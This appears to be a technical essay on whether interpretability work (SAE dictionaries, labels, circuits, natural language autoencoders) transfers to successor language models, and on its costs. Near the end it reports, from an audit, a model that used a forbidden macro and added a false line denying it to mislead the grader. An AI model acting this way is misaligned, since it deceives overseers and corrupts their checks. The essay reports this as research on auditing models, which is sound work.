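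Training a new dictionary on the successor may not reveal the feature either. Michaud and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which each feature is either present or absent. The training loss is 1 whenever a feature occurs that has no latent, and a smaller amount, λ, when it has one. For a feature that occurs on a share p of tokens, adding a latent saves

p(1 − λ)

With λ at 0.1, a latent for a feature on one token in 100 lowers the loss by 0.009, while a latent for the rare feature lowers it by 0.000009. A dictionary with N latents therefore does best by covering the N most common features. Features that form a continuous shape, such as the circle of months, can leave even fewer latents for rare features because each can take up many. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues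 don't know whether real dictionaries lose latents on this scale.

### Features for structure and features for meaning

If larger models gain abilities by adding features, it would help to know which kind they add. Chen and colleagues looked for a pattern among the latents they moved from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium by stitching. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent that fires on the last comma of a list fires on both sentences and counts as structural, while a latent for food fires only on the first and counts as semantic.

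Chen and colleagues measured transfer by multiplying each latent's activity at a token by how much the latent raises the score of the token that actually comes next, then correlating these products between the two models. Structural latents transferred consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the features that handle basic language stay similar.

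This is plausible, but the test could not have confirmed it. All the latents came from the smaller model's dictionary, so they could not include a feature that only the larger model has. A semantic latent with a low score is a feature of the smaller model that the map failed to preserve or that the larger model uses differently. The semantic group also included every latent that did not fire on all versions of a sentence, so some of its low scores may come from latents that fire erratically.

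A latent can also keep its old function and gain another. One latent in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, the latent did the same to a head there but also had the opposite effect, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat mysterious.

### When features appear during pretraining

Researchers can watch features form by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, for Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. As when comparing two models, the length of a latent's direction at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present there. Probes supported this reading because they detected a feature less accurately at checkpoints where its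 direction was short.

Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Once formed, features usually lasted. Most were present at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints, close to the maximum for a feature that starts at step 1,000.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), and the ratings correlated weakly with the time of the peak (0.31). Timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity. The pattern was clearer for some known types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that continue repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

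Ge and colleagues also linked features to the ability to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the interrupting phrase "near the desk" came later. Three of the later features were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the ability, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it.

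Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed similar grammar tasks in three models with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much removing a latent would hurt the model at each checkpoint, then calculated

share at one checkpoint = |effect there| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

For example, a latent for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after Pythia-1B had trained on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it became important between the first two checkpoints. The model's accuracy rose over roughly the same period, from about 50 per cent at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion, and then stayed level.

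The features kept changing after accuracy had stopped rising. A latent for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82, so it became important mainly after that point. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared features replaced separate features for single languages, again with little change in accuracy. A successor that scores the same as its predecessor on a test may therefore do the task with different features, so an old analysis can fail on existing capabilities as well as new ones.

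Other results suggest that the most basic features settle early. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features across checkpoints when they fired on the same tokens. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training, and most of these already existed at step 1,000. By the end of training, 64 per cent of the active features in the smaller model and 53 per cent in the larger one fired in contexts that overlapped with those of this persistent group.

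Removing the core from Pythia-410M raised prediction loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent latents. The difference in Pythia-160M was less certain (0.90 against 0.57, with overlapping error ranges). If later features build on an early core, a successor that continues from the old weights would probably keep that core. But the study counted a latent as active only if it fired on at least one token in 200, so it provides no evidence about rare features. Much of the core also concerned low-level matters, such as where characters begin and end.

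### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and score much higher in mathematics than the base models they are built from. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own solution is right, or by distillation, which trains it to imitate solutions from a model that already reasons well.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones. Part of the dispute concerns how many attempts the base model gets. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

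1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at a task in one attempt, it has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Training that raises its chance per attempt to 60 per cent looks like a new ability if the model gets one attempt, but makes almost no difference if it gets 200. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Yue and colleagues that often found this pattern. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites two other studies that report qualitatively new behaviour.

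In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model's advantage from parts of its base model. They first trained a dictionary of 5 to 15 latents on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The latents corresponded to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. A dictionary this small is also stable. When they retrained one with five seeds, 93 per cent of the latents matched.

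They then trained a steering vector in the base model for each kind of step. Finally, the base model wrote solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the tiny dictionary identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations. They measured how much of the gap in accuracy this hybrid closed:

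recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 39.1 per cent of the competition problems in the MATH500 test, and its reinforcement-trained version solved 58.6 per cent. The hybrid solved 55.2 per cent, so it recovered 83 per cent of the improvement. The table gives this recovery percentage for eight pairs of models. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and the last column covers 1,000 further competition problems.

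| Training | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 billion | 83 | 95 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 88 | 50 | 49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 94 | 60 | 49 |
| Distillation | 1.5 billion | −3 | 6 | −9 |
| Distillation | 8 billion | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| Distillation | 14 billion | 22 | 18 | 15 |
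| Distillation | 32 billion | 32 | 15 | 13 |

The average for reinforcement learning is 76 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for distillation, but the four distilled models average about 8 per cent. The higher figure fits only if it includes a ninth model that had both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They steered only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens for the reinforcement-trained models, so the vectors could hardly have supplied the answers.

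The 76 per cent average obscures lower recovery in larger models. On the two sets of competition problems, the hybrid recovered about 100 per cent of the smallest reinforcement-trained model's gain but only 49 to 60 per cent for the two largest. The rest of their gain came from something the hybrid did not capture.

The hybrid also relied on the reasoning model to decide when to steer and which kind of step to use. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random, recovery fell to between 20 and 28 per cent. An analysis of the base model could have included the steps, but not the learned rule for choosing among them. That rule might be the important part in a safety review. For instance, a model that already knows how to conceal an error becomes more dangerous if training teaches it when concealment is to its advantage.

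### Old features in new circuits

Low recovery doesn't prove that distillation creates new mechanisms, because the steering vectors may have been poor, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at one of the distilled pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and its reasoning version. It studies how the reasoning version backtracks, which means abandoning one approach and trying another.

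The base model and the reasoning model had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, when these were computed from their activations on the same solutions shortly before the text backtracks. Adding either direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding either to the base model's activations had no such effect. The base model apparently had the direction but didn't use it to backtrack, so someone who had labelled it there would have had no reason to mention backtracking.

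This direction is at most part of the mechanism. It was active in much of the text, including places with no backtracking, and random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" somewhat more often.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports new circuits more directly. The researchers traced circuits before and after training and listed the attention heads that were active only afterwards. Training the model to imitate worked solutions added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps. Reinforcement learning kept activating and dropping heads as the reward fluctuated, and left only a few new ones at the end.

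Park and colleagues' ablations provide weaker support. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing some of the new heads lowered the score on a 30-problem competition from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing some of them raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. The team also found the heads by contrasting typical openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine", so some of the heads may control style rather than reasoning.

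### Are there new features as well?

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same base on the same data, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitating full solutions. They fitted one crosscoder to the base and both trained models. Imitation produced many latents that were largely specific to the new model, while reinforcement learning produced few.

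They then selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and looked for latents that were more active in the trained model. In Qwen3-4B, 50 latents stood out on all five tests, and in Qwen2.5-7B 16 did. Forcing these latents to a high value in the base models corrected between 12 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and test. Switching them off in the trained models made between 14 and 46 per cent of the right answers wrong. This supports the view that the base models already had much of what they needed to answer the questions.

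The selection of questions makes these effects look stronger than they are. On these questions, the base model started with every answer wrong and the trained model with every answer right, so any disturbance could only move the scores in the expected direction. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1 per cent on a five-option test of everyday knowledge, about the same as guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 per cent. Part of what Qwen3-4B learned may therefore have been how to give an answer in the expected form.

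The form of an answer can also mislead researchers looking for reasoning features. Nagilla (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B on solutions filtered by reward and found latents that separated good solutions from bad ones. These latents mostly detected whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 per cent of the good solutions and 69 per cent of the bad ones, and a simple classifier using only the solutions' words could tell many of the good solutions from the bad.

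Other studies also find more reuse than invention. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined small models that learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. Training neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but it changed which features dominated in the middle layers. The researchers read activations only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed anything the models built while writing out their reasoning.

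*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking people and objects. It also cites a case in which training on human preferences bypassed an ability but left its mechanism in place. A successor that no longer shows a behaviour may therefore still contain the mechanism found in the old model, and later training could bring the behaviour back.

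### Which capabilities the evidence covers

These experiments cover grammar, repeated text, mathematics, general-knowledge questions and a simple game, in models with at most 32 billion parameters. The tool-use experiment by Shportko and colleagues extends this range only slightly. None of them examines a capability that first appeared in a frontier model. Anthropic's comparison of versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closest. It tracked the model's growing ability to recognise tests, but earlier models could already do this to some extent.

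Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for reuse. A base model has trained on a huge number of worked solutions, including many in which the writer checks a result or starts again, so it is not surprising that it can already do both. An ability with few examples in the pretraining text, such as coordinating thousands of copies of itself, might depend much more on features and circuits that form during later training.

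A developer could test this by repeating the hybrid experiment with two successive frontier models. It would choose tasks that only the successor can do, identify the kinds of step the successor takes when it succeeds, and try to steer the predecessor into taking them. High recovery would mean that the predecessor already had most of the mechanisms, so analyzing it would be a good place to start. Low recovery would be harder to interpret, because poor steering vectors could also cause it. The developer would then need to ablate the suspected new parts of the successor to see whether the ability depends on them.

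## How much of the work must be redone?

None of the experiments described so far measures how much of an analysis researchers must repeat when a developer replaces a frontier model. The closest measurement comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a dictionary for Pythia-160M with 30 to 50 per cent less computing by starting from a converted one. That result covers only one part of an analysis, in a model thousands of times smaller than the largest open ones. Any estimate for the whole analysis must rest on assumptions, though published costs give some idea of how realistic those assumptions are.

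### A rough estimate

Suppose an analysis has four parts: dictionaries, labels, circuits and validation. If part i took a share sᵢ of the original effort, and a team has to repeat a fraction rᵢ of it for the next model, the fraction redone is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + s₄r₄

The table shows this calculation for two imaginary teams. Team A spent half its effort on circuits, while team B spent most of its effort on dictionaries.

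| Part | Fraction to repeat | Team A's share of effort | Adds to A's total | Team B's share of effort | Adds to B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 50–70% | 20% | 10–14% | 60% | 30–42% |
| Labels | 10–50% | 10% | 1–5% | 20% | 2–10% |
| Circuits | 30–100% | 50% | 15–50% | 10% | 3–10% |
| Validation | 100% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Total** | | 100% | **46–89%** | 100% | **45–72%** |

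Only the range for dictionaries is based on a measured saving, and that measurement is incomplete even for small models. Chen and colleagues assumed that both models' activations were already stored, so their figure leaves out the compute needed to produce them. They also found that for small dictionaries, fitting the map between the models takes more compute than it saves.

The other ranges are guesses informed by the evidence on transfer. For labels, 10 per cent would cover spot checks on a dictionary whose latents keep their numbers, and 50 per cent would cover rewriting about half the labels. For circuits, the lower figure applies if the algorithms carry over and the team only has to find them in new places. The upper figure applies if Xu is right and every circuit must be derived afresh. Validation is at 100 per cent because test results from the old model may not hold for the new one.

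Circuits account for 35 of the 43 percentage points between team A's lower and upper totals. Settling whether circuits carry over to the next model would therefore narrow team A's estimate far more than any improvement in converting dictionaries. For team B, dictionaries are the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 12 of the 27 points between its totals.

The formula also needs a term, n, for the effort of analysing features and circuits the predecessor lacked, as a share of the original effort. The total work is then R + n. If n is 15 per cent, team A's total becomes 61 to 104 per cent, so analysing the successor could take more work than analysing the first model did. Better transfer methods can reduce R but not n, because there is no earlier work on these features and circuits to reuse.

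On the other hand, the four shares can be too high, because they leave out the work of inventing the methods and writing the code, most of which can be reused on the next model. If that work took 30 per cent of a first analysis and none of it had to be repeated, team A's range of 46–89 per cent would fall to 32–62 per cent. A team that starts with someone else's published tools gets no such reduction, because it never did that work.

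### What a set of dictionaries costs

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the most detailed figures in *Gemma Scope* (2024). They trained dictionaries for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and for a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Their main release has more than 400 dictionaries, with over 30 million latents in total. The project used more than 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020.

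Training a single dictionary takes much less compute than training the whole suite. With eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, the team could process a training batch for a dictionary of 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds. At 4,096 activations a batch, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, or roughly 24 hours. The suite took so much compute because it covers three places in each layer, with dictionaries of several sizes and levels of sparsity, and the team released more than 2,000 dictionaries counting every variant.

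Storage was the other large cost. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries of four bytes each, so 8 billion activations from one place in one layer fill about 115 terabytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, or 22,500 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once by rerunning the model.

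Stored activations can't be reused to train a dictionary for a new model. A Gemma 3 dictionary, for example, has to be trained on Gemma 3's activations, no matter how many of Gemma 2's have been saved. The old activations would be useful mainly to a team fitting a map between the two models, and only if the new model is run on the same text.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, its suite of tools for Gemma 3, nearly five times as much as for the first suite. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it also trained over a trillion parameters in total. The increase in data is a poor measure of the work needed to repeat an analysis, because the second suite covers five model sizes in full and includes new kinds of tools.

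*Qwen-Scope* reports the number of dictionaries and latents trained, but not the training costs. The Qwen team trained two dictionaries for each of the 272 layers across its seven models, for a total of 544 dictionaries with about 37 million latents.

How much of the effort goes into dictionaries depends mostly on how much of the model a team wants to cover. A team studying one layer of a model the size of Gemma 2 9B can retrain its dictionary in about a day, not counting the time needed to collect activations, so a saving of 30 to 50 per cent would hardly affect its plans. The same saving would matter a great deal to a team covering every layer of a frontier model, but nobody has shown that it applies at that size.

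### The price of labels and of checking them

Labels are cheap to write. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B write each label from 40 short texts that activate the latent, and estimated the price at $200 for a million latents. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives estimates of about $200 per million labels with GPT-4o-mini and $3,000 with the larger GPT-4o.

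Checking the labels costs more than writing them. In a test called detection, a language model reads a label and decides which of a set of texts activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 latents, with 100 texts each, costs $588 using Llama or $5,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama price is about 29 times the price of writing the labels. At these rates, writing labels for OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million GPT-4 latents would cost about $3,200, and checking them would cost about $94,000 with Llama or $880,000 with Claude.

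Transferring labels to a new model therefore saves less than it might seem to. A team that keeps all 16 million labels avoids spending $3,200, but it still has to check whether they describe what the latents do in the successor. Checking only a sample would save far more, and is reasonable if transfer works about equally well for every latent, but a small sample could easily miss failures concentrated among rare latents.

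Latents that rarely fire are also harder to label. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, about 30 per cent of the latents in a large dictionary fired no more than 200 times, and 15 per cent never fired. Finding enough examples for those latents would mean running the model on much more text, an expense that cheaper labels wouldn't reduce.

Prices have fallen since then. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for detection on 100,000 latents with Jev, a commercial model designed for short decisions. At that price, checking GPT-4's dictionary would cost about $9,300. But the paper also shows that some common checks are easier to pass than they seem.

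One of these is fuzzing, in which the software marks certain tokens in a text and a language model judges whether they fit the label. In a public collection of such tests for GPT-2, most texts had been cut so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule based only on whether the middle token was marked, without using the label, scored 98.5 per cent on a reconstruction of these tests. The three language models that were given the labels had scored 79 to 86 per cent.

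This shortcut doesn't work for detection, which involves no marks. The paper also found no clear evidence that such shortcuts change which latents score best, though the test covered only 49 latents. They can still change how high the scores are. In a related test, Jev predicted how strongly each token activates a latent. The average correlation between its predictions and the true activations was 0.48 on the centred texts and 0.33 on new texts cut at random places. The new texts also differed in length and in how many activated the latent, so the cutting may explain only part of the drop. A team comparing a predecessor's labels with a successor's should test both the same way, or it could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

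If effort is measured in money, labels should probably have a much smaller share than the 10 or 20 per cent in the table. Most of the expense is in checking them, which counts as validation, and the estimate already assumes all validation will be redone.

### What developers kept and what they rebuilt

According to Ognev and colleagues, researchers typically train and label a separate dictionary for every model. Google DeepMind did this when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) adapted the old code and tutorial and kept most of the earlier training method, including the learning rate and the three places in each layer where they read activations. But they started the single-layer dictionaries for the Gemma 3 base models from random weights, so they reused none of the Gemma 2 dictionaries.

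The researchers had to change some of the method. For example, they phased in the penalty on active latents over 50,000 training steps instead of 10,000. They also added tools that span several layers, which made the engineering harder. A second analysis can therefore take more work than the first simply because researchers attempt more.

McDougall and colleagues made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base models' dictionaries further on conversations, using answers that the chat models had written. They report that this sped up the training and made the two sets of dictionaries directly comparable. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment on Mistral-7B, such an update needed about 0.6 per cent as much text as a new dictionary. If the same figure held for a successor built on its predecessor's weights, team A's total would fall to between 36 and 75 per cent. It would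 fall further if the circuits had also survived the successor's extra training.

Not every team reuses existing dictionaries. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained new ones for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, although *Qwen-Scope* already covered base versions. They wanted to use public training text and to cover the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers as well as the residual stream, which was all the existing dictionaries covered.

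Anthropic trains a separate natural language autoencoder (NLA) for each model it studies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the tool, which describes activations in ordinary prose. Its verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and its reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the squared error, as it does for a dictionary, so the verbaliser is rewarded for including information that helps the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. They first learn from summaries written by another model, which brings explained variance to about 30 to 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 60 and 80 per cent.

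Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained separate NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They used the same training data and read activations two-thirds of the way through each model's layers, but chose the training settings and budget for each model individually. An NLA serves much of the same purpose as a dictionary and its labels, so a team that relies on one has to redo nearly all of that part of the work when the model changes.

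*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training an NLA for a small model, Qwen3-8B. The training took 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, with a batch size of 256 and eight trial descriptions for each activation. The researchers could reuse Anthropic's recipe on another developer's model, including reading activations two-thirds of the way through, but they had to train a new NLA.

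Findings from older models can still provide hypotheses about newer ones. Earlier research found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. After reading "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already represented "rabbit" as a possible end for the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same line, and the NLA's description suggested the same plan. They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

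The researchers could reuse the prompt and the hypothesis, but they had to run the experiment again. This suggests that the 100 per cent estimate for validation may be too high, since part of the original effort went into designing tests that later teams can reuse. If design accounts for half of the validation effort, team A's total falls by 10 points, to between 36 and 79 per cent.

Other findings about Opus 4.6 depended on its own training. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An analysis of an earlier model could not have revealed a mistake in Opus 4.6's training data, so this work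 belongs in the term n.

In one case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had been told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was treating this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though it didn't say so in its answer.

NLA descriptions must also be checked, because they often contain false details about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. In one, Opus 4.6 ignored a wrong answer from a calculation tool and reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. The researchers confirmed the NLA's explanation by tracing the influence of SAE latents, so they needed an SAE dictionary for Opus 4.6 as well as an NLA.

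A new NLA may be unnecessary when the successor is a lightly fine-tuned copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that training one for every such copy would cost more than the audit. The researchers instead applied existing NLAs to 12 models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions revealed a model's secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, and named another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent.

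*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that NLAs keep working on lightly fine-tuned models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model in the study. If this decline grows with model size, reusing NLAs could work less well for frontier models, whose post-training is also much heavier than the fine-tuning in these tests.

When the models' weights are unrelated, researchers may be able to keep part of a description tool and train only an adapter, as in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) took a similar approach to labels, training a label writer on a 27-billion-parameter model and connecting it to smaller ones. The label writer produced better labels for a 1-billion-parameter model than a writer trained for that model did, but it brought no improvement for a 4-billion-parameter model. Developers usually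 need to go the other way, from an older model to a more capable one, and these tests don't show how well that works.

### Keeping up with releases

Suppose a full analysis took 24 months. Redoing 46 per cent of it would take 11 months, and redoing 89 per cent would take 21. A developer releasing a model every four months would launch two more before the team finished even the 11-month update, and Anthropic's Opus models came out at shorter intervals than that. If analysing new structure added another 15 per cent of the full analysis, the 11-month update would take nearly 15 months.

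To keep up, a team needs

(R + n) × T ≤ g

where T is the time a full analysis takes and g is the gap between releases. Even with no new structure, a four-month gap and an R of 46 per cent require a full analysis to take no more than 8.7 months. With an R of 89 per cent, the limit is 4.5 months. If T stays at 24 months, R has to fall to 17 per cent. Team A could not get there even if its dictionaries, labels and circuits all carried over perfectly, because validation alone makes up 20 per cent of its work.

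Shortening T may therefore be more realistic than relying on better transfer. A team with enough chips can train dictionaries for different layers at the same time. Circuit analysis is harder to speed up by adding people, because the result of one experiment often determines the next, but AI agents could run each experiment faster. If they cut a full analysis to four months, a team could start afresh with every release and still keep up. Reusing old work would then save money but would no longer be necessary to finish in time.

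A team can also limit itself to specific questions. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview without waiting for a complete account of either model. Several investigations began with one odd behaviour, such as an answer in the wrong language. This kind of work can be finished between releases, but it leaves most of the model unexamined, so the next team has explanations of a few behaviours instead of a full analysis to update.
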